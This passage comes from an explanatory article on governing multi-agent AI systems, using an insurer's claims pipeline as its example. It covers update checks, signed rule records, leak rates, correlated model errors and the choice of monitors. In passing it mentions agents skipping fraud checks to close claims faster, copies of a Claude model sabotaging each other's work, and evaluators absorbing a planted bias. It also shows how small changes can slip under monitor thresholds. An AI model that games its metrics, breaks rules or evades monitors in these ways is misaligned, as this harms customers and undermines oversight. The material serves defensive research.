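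Stricter settings can make the process very conservative. In another test, it caught every faulty update but had an error rate of 54% to 64%. The paper calls these errors false acceptances, but since no faulty update got through, they must be rejections of good updates.

Qin and colleagues also planted the faults themselves, designing them to match the four checks. An unplanned change in priorities would probably look more like the borderline faults that the first checks missed. One of these raised the rate of anomalies by 0.04, just under the limit of 0.05. The behaviour check compares each update with the version currently in use, so five such updates in a row could raise the rate by 0.20 without any of them reaching the limit.

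Shadow running can't fully test a component that talks to people. A shadow version of the customer-facing agent never gets replies to its own messages, so it can't show how it would behave after ten minutes with an angry customer. Some changes also bypass the whole process because they don't arrive as updates that anyone could check, such as a note in the shared memory or a new model served under a "latest" name.

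### Keeping rules outside the agents' memory

Checks on updates do nothing about constraint drift, which can weaken a rule between one update and the next. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue that a rule has force only if it is present when an agent acts, applies to the authority under which the agent acts, and allows a check of what the action would do. Someone must also be able to work out afterwards why the system allowed the action. They list five ways in which rules lose this force, shown here with invented examples:

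| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example in the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary drops or blurs the rule | "Never close a flood claim without a visit" becomes "take care with floods" |
| Authority | Permission widens as agents delegate work | An agent that may read bank details starts changing them |
| Information flow | Protected information passes through an unchecked channel | A medical record appears in a message between two agents |
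| Accountability | The log omits why an action was allowed | Nobody can tell who approved a payment |
| Utility-induced | Breaking the rule makes the results look better | Agents skip fraud checks, and claims close faster |

Their remedy, Constraint State Governance, takes the rules out of the conversation. Each rule becomes a digitally signed record containing a fingerprint of its wording, a test that software can run, the situations it covers, its priority, its expiry date and its version number. The software also keeps a fingerprint of all the rules and permissions currently in force, and an agent must present this fingerprint with every critical action. The action goes ahead only if it passes every check:

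$$\text{allow} = \text{current} \land \text{authorised} \land \text{in scope} \land \text{flow permitted} \land \text{rules satisfied} \land \text{evidence supplied}$$

The first of these checks deals directly with uneven updates. If the insurer adds a rule on Monday and the orchestrator still uses Friday's rules, the orchestrator's fingerprint no longer matches and the software stops the payment. The check also still works if a summary drops the rule, as in the compaction tests.

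Li and colleagues tested a reduced version on AgentLeak, a collection of 4,979 recorded agent runs from healthcare, finance, law and business. They replayed the records and counted how many leaked private information through each channel:

| | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on final answers | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
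| Check on every channel | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The filter on final answers would have looked effective to anyone who read only those answers, but it left total exposure almost unchanged. However, agents in a replay can't react to filtered messages. A live agent that received a message with half the details removed might ask for them again by another route or make a worse decision. The replay also covered only information flow and accountability, so the check on outdated rules, which matters most for uneven updates, remains untested.

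Strict enforcement can also make a system useless. The strictest policy that Li and colleagues tried prevented all leaks, but it also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and allowed leaks in 1.7% of cases.

Li and colleagues also sketch a proof that any critical action that goes ahead has satisfied every rule in force. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or produce two records with the same fingerprint, which modern cryptography makes reasonable. It also assumes that every critical action passes through the check and that each rule has a test that correctly recognises violations. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Software can easily test whether a payment exceeds $500, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a letter deals honestly with a customer. Li and colleagues accept that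 people will have to judge whether some rules have been followed.

Even a perfect check would only keep the system within its limits. If an assessor started to resolve every doubt against the customer, each refusal would still pass the check because it would break no rule.

### One model throughout, or a mixture

The insurer could also limit divergence by running every component on the same model. The components would then change on the same day, and a new model would probably interpret all their prompts in a similar way, so any gaps between the components should change little. The insurer would also have only one retirement date to plan for. Different prompts and memories could still make the components diverge, as they did when three copies of one Claude model sabotaged each other's work.

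The disadvantage of using copies is that they tend to do the same thing at the same moment. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a game-building task, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time and lowered their own rewards. Agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the queue accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

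However, different models give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

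For an insurer choosing a monitor, the important number is how often the monitor accepts the assessor's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If they accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

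If the assessor and the monitor each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). Gorbett and colleagues, using one method of reading models' internal activity, found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8% of false statements (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8). With 0.26, both would accept 8.2%. The insurer could get almost the same benefit by using a monitor from the assessor's model family and reducing the monitor's error rate from 20% to 15%.

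Their measurements support this. Across 15 open models, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the order reversed, with 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

Larger mixtures have a similar limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote among models can't get a question right if every model gets it wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted only about 2%, so testing components in pairs can make a mixture look safer than it is. In Chen's tests, combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

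Using different models in a team also did not stop the agents from converging once they talked. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents judge code, job applicants and scientific papers over several rounds. The agents' scores moved closer together and towards the extremes. In the hiring task, the researchers told one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates. The other evaluators picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the biased evaluator. Teams that combined different models had the same problems.

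Mixing different models can still be worthwhile. Chen found that a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity (2026)* reports that mixed teams beat teams of the same size built on the best single model on a test of formal logic. Mixtures can also be cheaper. In *Dr. MAS (2026)*, a search system used a larger model as its verifier and smaller ones for searching and answering. It performed about as well as a system that used the larger model throughout, but cost 42% less and had 32% less delay.

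The insurer benefits most from using a different model for the monitor, because the monitor's job is to find the other parts' mistakes. It should choose that model by counting the errors it shares with the assessor, since a different brand doesn't guarantee different errors. Suppose the assessor gets 40 of 400 old claims wrong. On the same 400 claims, one candidate monitor makes 30 errors and shares 20 of them with the assessor, while another makes 36 and shares 10. The second is less accurate overall but would let through half as many of the assessor's mistakes.
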